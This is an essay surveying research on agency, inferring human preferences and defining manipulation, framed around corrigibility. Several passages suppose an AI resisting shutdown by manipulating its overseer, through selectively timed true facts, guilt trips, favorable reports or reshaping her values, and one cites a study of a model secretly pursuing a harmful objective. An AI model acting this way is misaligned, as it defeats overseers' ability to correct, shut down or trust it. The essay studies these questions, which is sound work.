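They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid towards a goal square beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it off course. When they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching that area also fell, even though the agent played perfectly, because accidental success had become easier and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The score measures evidence that the system pursues a goal, and is a poor measure of how strongly it wants anything.

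The score also measures the prediction against chance. The mouse's 0.53 bits show that the pattern exists, but a Martian who can already predict every turn from the mouse's nerve cells learns nothing more about its turns by hearing that it likes cheese. Whether the pattern is useful to an observer depends on what else she knows and how hard the calculations are for her.

### Reference frames and the thermostat

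Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on the frame, for example when judging whether a thermostat is an agent.

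The thermostat's output is an electrical signal if the boundary encloses only the box on the wall, and heat if it also encloses the boiler. The same problem arises with people. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

To decide whether the thermostat is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to include. Kenton and colleagues note that their own test can detect an agent with one set of variables and none with another. A thermostat on its own does not adapt to being wired backwards, and will go on heating a hot room. But a system that includes the engineers who designed it does adapt, because they would have built it differently if its switch had worked the other way round.

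Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves exactly as it should if its goal is 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. It changes its output when the room cools, but someone who counts only changes to its rule will say that it never adapts, because the rule is fixed.

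Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support, because a judgement can depend on a choice even when some choices are much better than others. In physics, a cup on a moving train is at rest in one reference frame and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in another. An exact rule converts between the two, but nobody has such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

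Many choices about where to draw an agent's boundary also make no difference to whether it counts as an agent. An overseer is an agent whether or not we count her glasses as part of her. The boundary matters more if all she reads about the AI is summaries the AI writes, because it is then unclear whether the system that decides on a shutdown includes the AI. Bohr's stick raises the same problem, but the AI, unlike the stick, has an interest in the outcome.

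Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that a measure like that of MacDermott and colleagues shows only how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. A mouse that wants the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random, so whether we can call it goal-directed depends on how we set up the model.

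They also ask which goal a mouse has when it goes for the cheese. It may want this piece, any piece, or just something to fill its stomach. Similarly, an overseer who orders a program stopped may want to stop only that copy or every copy.

The most practical objection involves two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the usual methods don't allow. Game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for corrigibility because an overseer and an AI that anticipate each other are in the same position as the mice.

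Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded, so this is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals. Xu and Rivera had looked for signs of goal-directedness in a model's activations, the values it computes as it runs, rather than in its weights.

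None of this implies that agency is a matter of taste, because how well a model fits a system is a fact. Dennett made much the same reply in 1981. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that choice doesn't affect whether the stance works.

### Goals that explain nothing

The broken thermostat is an instance of a general theorem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She tries to interpret the system as an ideal agent by inventing an environment that it believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that this event happens at least once in that environment.

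They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For instance, if success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that for any deterministic system there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In that environment, any departure from the system's behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A system that behaves randomly can't be uniquely optimal, because it mixes several deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well.

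Even a sensible interpretation of a system's behaviour can attribute odd beliefs to it. Suppose that after its first step a system has a 90% chance of having succeeded and landed in world X, and a 10% chance of having failed and landed in world Y. It can't tell which. To succeed on its next step, it would need to take action A if it is in X, or action B if it is in Y. It only needs to succeed once, so nothing it does in X matters any more, and it should choose B. This choice reflects both what the system believes and what it still has reason to care about, so an observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that it was sure of being in Y, even though the evidence points strongly to X.

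McGregor and colleagues note that the theorem challenges methods that try to recognise agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it gives every deterministic system the top score if the goal can be any function of the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

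So trivial interpretations are always available, and the concept of an agent needs some way to rule them out. McGregor and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet have one. Abel and colleagues suggest developing Dennett's idea into a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. We would then no longer attribute a goal to the stuck thermostat, because we can predict its behaviour just as well by saying that it is stuck. Weighting goals by simplicity, as Orseau and colleagues can do, has a similar effect, because a goal that amounts to "do exactly this, then exactly this" takes as long to write down as the behaviour it is meant to explain. Millhouse (2021), a philosopher who wanted a more firmly realist version of Dennett's patterns, proposes that a physical system properly contains a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern.

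Dennett adds a reason to expect fewer rival interpretations of more complicated systems. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat in particular. But it could be given an eye that can spot people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition rules out other jobs the same machinery could do, until in practice only one interpretation is left. People are far more complicated than any thermostat, so an attempt to reinterpret an overseer as a machine for regulating water tanks would quickly fail.

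### A test that leaves out the observer

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of someone's perspective. They propose a condition that a system must meet to be an agent, based only on how it processes information. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have an internal state that depends on past inputs, but apply a fixed rule. In Class III, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

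R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here, I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that turns I into R, and G is the way T is updated. Only Class III systems can be agents, so a thermostat cannot be one.

Kagan and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated circuits. The Class II example is a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it earlier. When they drive it with a repeating signal and plot its output against its input, it traces the same loop each time. A version with added adjustment traces a loop that drifts, because its sensitivity is changing. This difference makes the condition measurable, which is an advantage over most philosophical definitions. The condition is also easy to meet, since a simulated electronic component meets it, but they offer it only as a necessary condition.

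The test probably still depends on the observer, though. G never changes, so if we count T as part of the system's internal state, a Class III system is a Class II system with a larger state and a fixed update rule. The difference depends on which quantities we call "state" and which we call "rule", the kind of choice Abel and colleagues describe in their argument about adaptation. Kagan and colleagues themselves list the same kind of thermostat under two classes, calling it "on/off" in Class I and "bang-bang" in Class II.

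### Whether a stronger predictor would still use the concept

The concept of an agent may be most useful to those who can't follow the details of a mind, just as temperature is for those who can't track every molecule in a gas.

*Vingean Agency*, a forum post by Abram Demski, develops this idea. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters much cleverer than oneself. A club player can predict that a grandmaster will beat him, but he can't predict her moves, since otherwise he could play as well as she does. Seeing her as someone who is trying to win lets him foresee the result without the steps. In the discussion of the post, the cases range from a predictor, Bob, who is much weaker than the agent, Alice, to a Bob who is much stronger. One commenter suggests that a Bob of limited ability should record specific beliefs Alice is known to hold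 and use them to predict what she does in closely related matters.

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, another forum post, goes further and suggests that agency is often just the observer's failure to explain and predict. On this view, video game characters seem less like agents the longer one plays, and people would seem like automatons to a perfect predictor. But failure to predict can't be enough for agency, since nobody can predict a fair die and nobody thinks it is an agent. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a father may know exactly which biscuit his daughter will take and still think she wants it.

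An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps toward it even when no agent is involved. A gas released in one corner of a room will spread out evenly, although no one can say where any molecule will go. But the gas lacks the sensitivity that Kenton and colleagues test for. The grandmaster would play quite differently if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, however well someone can predict her. So observers find the concept of an agent useful because of their own limits, but the sensitivity it describes exists regardless of those limits.

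Even an AI that predicts its overseer better than she predicts it couldn't feasibly reason from physics alone, as Dennett's Martians do. Using the physical stance to predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him requires tracing light from the brick to his eye and then signals through his nerves to his muscles. Dennett says that this will always be intractable, while the intentional stance makes the prediction easy.

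A better psychology is a more serious rival to the concept of an agent than physics is. It would perhaps treat the overseer as a bundle of habits, moods and partly independent systems in her brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two people who bet on the same stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found order in those errors and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only about 5% of the time. Jones may still get just as rich, because he can calculate faster and place more bets. Dennett counts both patterns as real. Scientists also give up some accuracy for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

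An AI would probably use both as well. It would treat the overseer as an agent for everyday predictions, such as when she will be back from lunch, and switch to the finer model when the precision was worth the extra effort. It would be likely to switch when trying to talk her out of a shutdown. The AI's world model would then still contain the concept of an agent, but the AI would not use that concept in the situation where corrigibility most needs it.

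There are two reasons to expect even an accurate world model to keep some role for the concept of an agent. First, Dennett notes that events sometimes depend on whether someone believes a particular thing, and on nothing else about that person. Anyone who plans to influence people has to find these cases, so a skilled manipulator would need the concept of belief more than a passive forecaster does. Second, a strong AI will have to deal with other strong AIs that it can't outpredict, including its own successors. It would need the concept of an agent for them, though it might still put people in the same category as thermostats.

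The concept of an agent is least reliable when people are confused. Dennett accepts that when someone deceives herself or holds contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes. For example, an overseer may suspect that an AI's reports are too good to be true but avoid thinking about it because the project is behind schedule. If the AI then sends her another favorable report, even a perfect model of her brain might not settle whether the report changed her mind.

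## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

A world model that treats the overseer as an agent still has to represent what she wants. Otherwise the AI can't tell whether it helped or harmed her by changing her mind. The obvious evidence is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. Most methods assume that she chooses the action with the highest score, apart from random mistakes.

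Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what she wants. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function that gives everything the same score fits any behaviour, and that multiplying every score by ten does not change what she should do. Her behaviour in one environment may also be the best choice under two quite different reward functions, but an observer can often tell these apart by watching her in other environments.

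In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine what people want if the observer doesn't assume they are rational. People aren't rational; for example, they will pay more for a box of chocolates after thinking about an unrelated high number.

### Any want fits any behaviour

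Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The reward R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. All her good sense and all her biases are in the planner. A pair is compatible with her actual policy π if

p(R) = π

They let the AI know π perfectly, so it can already predict everything she will do and has nothing more to learn by watching.

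Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. A person's behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

An AI might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't. The regret of the AI's policy σ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for her reward:

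Reg(σ, R) = V\*(R) − V(σ, R)

where V is the total score a policy can expect and V\* is the highest possible total. For any σ, some R makes this regret at least half as large as the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

To see why, compare R with its negative, −R. Under R, σ falls short of the best policy by some amount. Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, and σ falls short of it by some amount too. The two shortfalls add up to the gap between R's best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. Suppose an AI must decide whether to order cake for a stranger. The largest possible regret is 2, from choosing an option worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no rule can guarantee less.

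### The woman who refuses cake

Suppose a colleague offers Ruth cake every afternoon and she always refuses. Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including hers. In the notation below, R_π is the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

| Pair | Score for refusing | Score for eating | How Ruth chooses | If an AI talks her into eating |
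| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the scores are | Neither helped nor harmed |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score now | Harmed by 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score now | Helped by 1 |

In the first pair, Ruth acts from habit and wants nothing. In the second, she wants only to do exactly what she does. In the third, she always chooses wrongly. All three pairs predict every refusal, but they lead to different verdicts on the AI. These verdicts assume that her scores stay the same after the AI has talked to her.

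Ruth's friends might instead think that she likes cake but cares more about her blood sugar, and somewhat overestimates what one slice would do to it. In that case, the AI may have helped her if it corrected the mistake. But this explanation also has a reversed version, in which she dislikes cake, wants to be ill, and stays healthy because she is so bad at getting what she wants.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

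When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A program that produces the simplest pair fitting Ruth's behaviour needs only one short extra instruction, to run the pair's planner on its reward, to produce her policy π. Each of the three degenerate pairs then needs only another short instruction or two, such as "ignore the scores and do π", so its shortest program is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's.

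The reversed version of the friends' explanation is also cheap. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Two changes of sign turn an explanation in which Ruth wants to be well into one in which she wants to be ill.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the friends' explanation is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like changing a sign are short. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures, such as a Ruth who follows habit in half of all situations and is greedy in the rest.

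They also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, but this is a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It also has to draw a line between bias and preference, and people draw that line differently. In experiments on a famous puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy.

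This doesn't prove the conjecture. Any theory goes beyond the data it explains, and it can still be the shortest way to produce them. A program that reproduces everything Ruth would ever do must be enormous anyway, and the shortest one might well contain something like her goals and her way of pursuing them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to generate her policy in the same way.

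This objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because whether it is a few symbols longer or shorter than the sensible one depends on trivial matters, such as whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest. Physicists could also put two minus signs into their theories without having to choose between the versions, since both would predict the same experimental results. But an AI that wants to help Ruth would do opposite things depending on which pair it accepted, so it has to choose.

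### Overriding what someone wants

Advertisers can manipulate people into buying a product, and a naive learner would then conclude that people like it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planner-reward pairs to define a broad kind of manipulation. A person, Ruth, has a policy that covers every situation, including those in which someone has deceived or drugged her. If a planner p and a reward function R together produce that policy, an AI overrides her reward function when it puts her in a situation where following the policy leads to high regret, as measured by R. A manipulative advertisement, unlike an informative one, leads her to act badly by her own reward.

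Suppose Ruth refuses cake when her colleague offers it but eats it after the AI has talked to her. If her reward favours refusing in both situations, eating the cake goes against it, so the AI has overridden her. But her behaviour fits a "twisted" reward just as well, one that favours refusing before the talk and eating after it. By that reward she acts correctly both times, and the AI has overridden nothing. The same is true if her reward is always zero, because no action is then worse than another. So the definition can't separate persuasion from manipulation until someone chooses which reward to attribute to her, and her behaviour doesn't determine that choice.

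Even if the AI somehow has the right pair, the definition has another fault, because it has no neutral starting point. If the AI could correct Ruth's fear of one slice but leaves her alone, it counts as overriding her, because she goes on acting worse than she could. An AI that followed the definition would take control away from anyone who isn't perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition leaves out "mental integrity" and "self-determination".

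The twisted reward can change what the AI does even if the AI considers it unlikely. Suppose Ruth's life scores 0.60 by her present wants, and the AI could turn her into someone who lives for collecting bottle tops. Her new life would score 0.59 by her present wants and 1 by a bottle-top reward. An AI that is 95% sure her present wants are the right standard expects 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.61, from converting her, so it converts her.

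### What this says about natural latents

Armstrong (2020) concludes in *Learning human preferences* that any variable one can extract from a person's policy in a simple way will typically be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. If simple variables tended to capture preferences alone, one could separate preferences from the rest, which is impossible according to the theorem.

The theorem doesn't rule out that wants are natural latents. A natural latent must be redundant, which means that each observable determines it. Suppose the observables are Ruth's behaviour last year and her behaviour this year. If we assume nothing about her planner, her behaviour in either year fits every reward function, so her wants aren't redundant. But an economist who assumes that Ruth chooses sensibly can infer from either year that she would rather not eat cake. He has found what a sensible person would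 have to want to act as she does. That quantity is redundant, and anyone who predicts Ruth as well as he does can calculate it. They can also calculate its reverse, and her behaviour doesn't show which of the two to call her want.

People constantly judge what others want from their behaviour, and they mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have derived from observation alone. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong traces these assumptions to our evolved empathy. This empathy made it easy for people to attribute lightning to Thor's anger, though electromagnetism is a far simpler explanation. A superintelligent AI without it could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says it wouldn't be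 wrong. Dennett could reply, as he did about the lectern, that we learn nothing about a person from a claim of rationality that would fit any behaviour.

The number of normative assumptions an AI needs matters a great deal. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, perhaps that anchoring (the effect of the irrelevant number) is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The AI could then use psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia as information about people, instead of treating them only as more human behaviour.

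In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for an AI to separate using a few examples. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and notes that the brain reuses part of its disgust response for moral feelings about purity. An AI could then learn a category of "preference" that fits the examples but misclassifies new cases, and making the AI smarter wouldn't fix this.

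In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a man eats cake every night and wishes he didn't, both the eating and the wish are evidence about what he wants, and the difference between them may reveal a bias. This comparison would probably reduce the number of assumptions needed, but we would still have to assume how far to trust what he says he approves of, since he might be saying it to please someone else, such as his doctor.

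### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Later work examines how well a learner can infer what a person wants after assuming a model of how people choose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models, and how far a real person can depart from a model before it leads to false conclusions.

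A person's irrationality can hinder or help a learner trying to infer what she wants, according to *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), which simulated biased people in small random environments, on a grid and on a road. Mistakes can, for instance, show how strong a preference is. Someone who always picks the better of two cakes reveals only which one she prefers. If she picks it 60% of the time, and the learner knows how her errors depend on the stakes, the learner can also infer that she values the two almost equally.

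An AI that tries to correct a person's bias faces a harder problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who may, for example, give too much weight to the present. Suppose an AI infers such a person's reward and then plans for her with more patience than she has, as a helpful AI often would. In nearly every environment, for any reward there is another that explains her behaviour equally well but would change the AI's plan. The exception is when she and the AI give the next step the same weight relative to the current one.

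A person's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their wants, so the same choice can reflect different wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but believes that vegetables are healthier, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

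Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be disastrous. Their example has three states, which can be pictured as ordinary life, a day at the airport and a day on holiday. Each day of ordinary life scores 0, the airport day −1 and the holiday 100. If ordinary life lasts 100 days on average between trips, the best plan is to go on holiday whenever possible, which gives an average score of 99/102, or about 0.97, a day.

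Suppose that the learned reward is right about everything except the airport, which it scores at 5 because people are so often glad to be there. An AI that maximises this reward can average (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, by continuing to take holidays, or 5 a day by staying at the airport for ever, so it stays. Staying there is really worth −1 a day to the person, which is the worst possible average.

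Standard methods tend to cause this kind of mistake because they ask people to compare short clips of behaviour and assume that people judge only what happens in the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people who also judge a clip by where it seems to be heading, and finds that the usual methods don't generally learn an aligned reward from their comparisons. The 2026 paper proves that, with the shortest clips, the learner records the whole expected future value of a state as if it were immediate reward. The people in this model are rational and know what they want, so the mistake doesn't come from their biases.

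In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies to test whether they could get people to express their preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes, which could give the algorithm better data. But if someone's answers change afterwards, we can't tell from the answers alone whether she is reporting the same wants more clearly or has adopted new ones.

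### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem covers only a person's policy, not the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and may want either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls. She wanted the money if she judged his hand by the odds and so expected to win, but she wanted to flatter him if she judged it by his confident manner and so expected to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same move, but knowing how she reasoned would distinguish them.

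This works only if the observer knows which part of the process is Alice's estimate of the odds. In a computer program, a variable's name may identify it, but neurons have no such labels, and an observer could describe the same circuit as a belief, a want or a habit.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to reward signals in the brain. For example, a woman eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgust. On reflection, she attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects, so she partly discounts it as evidence about her values. On this view, a person's values are a structure in her mind that her choices reveal only imperfectly.

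The proposal makes it more promising to treat wants as latent variables, because brain signals, choices and later regrets could all be evidence about the same hidden variable. But it still requires normative assumptions. When the woman discounts her disgust as a mere reflex, she is separating bias from preference, and someone else might say that she really doesn't want to eat insects. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz also doubts that the brain keeps values in one place, and argues that identifying them with its explicit representations of value or reward is incomplete.

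### Carrying a want into a new situation

In later work, Armstrong assumes that a person's wants are underdetermined and asks how an AI should extend them anyway. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as safely extending a concept or goal from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. The approach is meant for "model splintering", in which the features that defined the concept no longer occur together as the world or the world model changes.

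The video game CoinRun shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. The training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and the program had learned the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) built an agent that extends the goal correctly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes the general method, in which the AI generates several possible interpretations of its goal when two features that used to occur together separate.

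An AI can learn from a change in its world model that a concept has split, but it can't always learn which part to keep. In the interview, Armstrong says that even temperature splits into two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the neuroscience of what feeling hot is like. An AI asked to keep Ruth warm would have to know which of them she cares about. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human value for an AI to find, so no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it must fail. He regards corrigibility itself as an extrapolation from the familiar idea of a well-intentioned assistant to a superhuman AI.

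In *Value generalisation theory of change*, a 2026 forum post, Armstrong considers the idea of feedback from a well-informed, uncoerced person meaningful but impossible to define formally. An AI that points a gun at someone is coercing her. An AI that tells her that her child will die unless she acts at once also puts her under enormous pressure, but she would want to be told if the danger were real and the AI had neither arranged it nor let it develop. Armstrong expects people to face situations for which they don't yet have criteria for what counts as pressure or trickery. An AI that had learned only their present criteria could steer them into such a situation without counting that as either.

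## Attempts to define manipulation precisely

If manipulation is one natural concept, people who define it independently should agree about which acts it covers, even if their wording differs. Philosophers and AI researchers have written enough definitions to check this on particular cases.

In the first test case, a doctor tells a smoker the true risks of smoking, and the smoker quits. In the second, an AI persuades its overseer not to want to shut it down, using true facts that it secretly chose and timed to keep itself running. Almost anyone would say the doctor informed the smoker, and most people would say the AI manipulated the overseer. Corrigibility needs a definition of manipulation that agrees with both judgments.

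### What the person would otherwise have wanted

One way to detect interference with someone's values is to compare them with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure of this kind in 2024. Slightly condensed, his formula is

manipulation(π) = (1 + D) / S − 1

Here π is the AI's policy. S measures how similar the person's likely values under that policy are to her likely values under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two are identical. D is the power she loses because of the AI, or zero if she loses none. Harms counts a person as powerful if the world turns out better by her own values when she acts on them than when she acts on other values picked at random.

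Suppose the smoker would still want to smoke with 90% probability if the doctor said nothing, and with 30% probability after their talk. Harms suggests e^(−K) as one possible similarity function, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old. This makes S about 0.36, so the doctor scores about 1.8. An AI that reduces the chance that its overseer wants a shutdown from 90% to 30% also scores 1.8, or more if she loses power as well.

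Harms admits that his measure would discourage an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome, even by discussing the history of philosophy, and says he knows of no better one. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks this understates the problem, because plain facts can change what a person wants. The doctor could be defended on the grounds that he changed only the beliefs of the smoker, who had wanted a long life all along, but the same defence would apply to the AI, because the overseer had always wanted what was best for the laboratory.

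The comparison is also a problem when other people are trying to influence the overseer. If a salesman would have won her over without the AI, an AI that keeps her values as they would have been in its absence can't protect her from him. Harms worries that it might even have to finish persuading her itself. He suggests comparing the AI with one that freezes for only a minute, so that the AI could still help her keep the salesman out.

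*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty with recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Users' opinions change anyway, so researchers have tried to estimate how they would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean posts in date order, a random selection, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and each gives a different baseline.

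### Influence that the person doesn't notice

In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence counts as hidden only if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The smoker knows that the doctor is trying to change his mind, and how, so the doctor isn't manipulating him. The AI is manipulating the overseer, because she can't see how it chose its facts. It would stop manipulating her if it told her that it had picked them because it wanted to keep running.

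Even the doctor's case is less clear when we consider the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than that 10% die. Few of them will notice the effect. A doctor has to use some wording, but that doesn't make every choice of wording innocent. Similarly, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but it would still be wrong to shove a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

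A bigger problem is that people often manipulate one another openly. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives two examples. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has made. Taylor hates drinking but drinks anyway to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. Klenk uses these cases against a different definition, but they count against this one too, since nothing in them is hidden. An AI could do the same to its overseer by telling her that it will suffer terribly if she presses the button.

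Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence is either persuaded, if she assents to it, or coerced, if she doesn't. Carola would then have been coerced. This keeps the definition simple, but a rule against manipulation would no longer cover guilt trips and nagging. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, more cautiously treat secrecy as a proxy for manipulation that is good but sometimes fails, as it does with guilt trips.

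Secrecy seems to matter a great deal in practice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them saw warnings during the conversation that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the others' did. The effect may not come entirely from the loss of secrecy, because the warnings also explained how the tactics could harm them.

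An early version of the model was so blatant that volunteers often recognised its manipulative intent without help, and Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. Their definition of manipulation requires the objective to be hidden from the user, so the early version was arguably not manipulating the volunteers who recognised its intent.

Susser and colleagues object to manipulation because it undermines a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If that is right, we can't identify manipulation by looking for a loss of autonomy.

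### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than offering a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The first two concern the AI rather than the person it influences.

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward during training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path from the AI's actions to its reward that passes through the person. For example, the AI's words might affect whether the overseer wants to shut it down, which affects whether it keeps running and collects more reward. An AI has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues cite one test, under which an action is intended if the system did it, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to do better. Requiring intent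 excludes accidents, such as a manipulative act by a system still trying out actions at random.

Incentive and intent alone don't separate the test cases. The doctor plans what to say, and may also have an incentive if the clinic pays a bonus for every patient who quits. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has an incentive to change what she believes about maths, and must act on that incentive to be useful. A definition based on incentive and intent therefore also needs to include covertness or harm.

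Defining manipulation so that it requires harm creates another difficulty. On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If the laboratory really is better off with the AI running, the AI hasn't harmed the overseer, and so by this definition it hasn't manipulated her. But people want an AI to be corrigible because it might be wrong about whether keeping it running is better.

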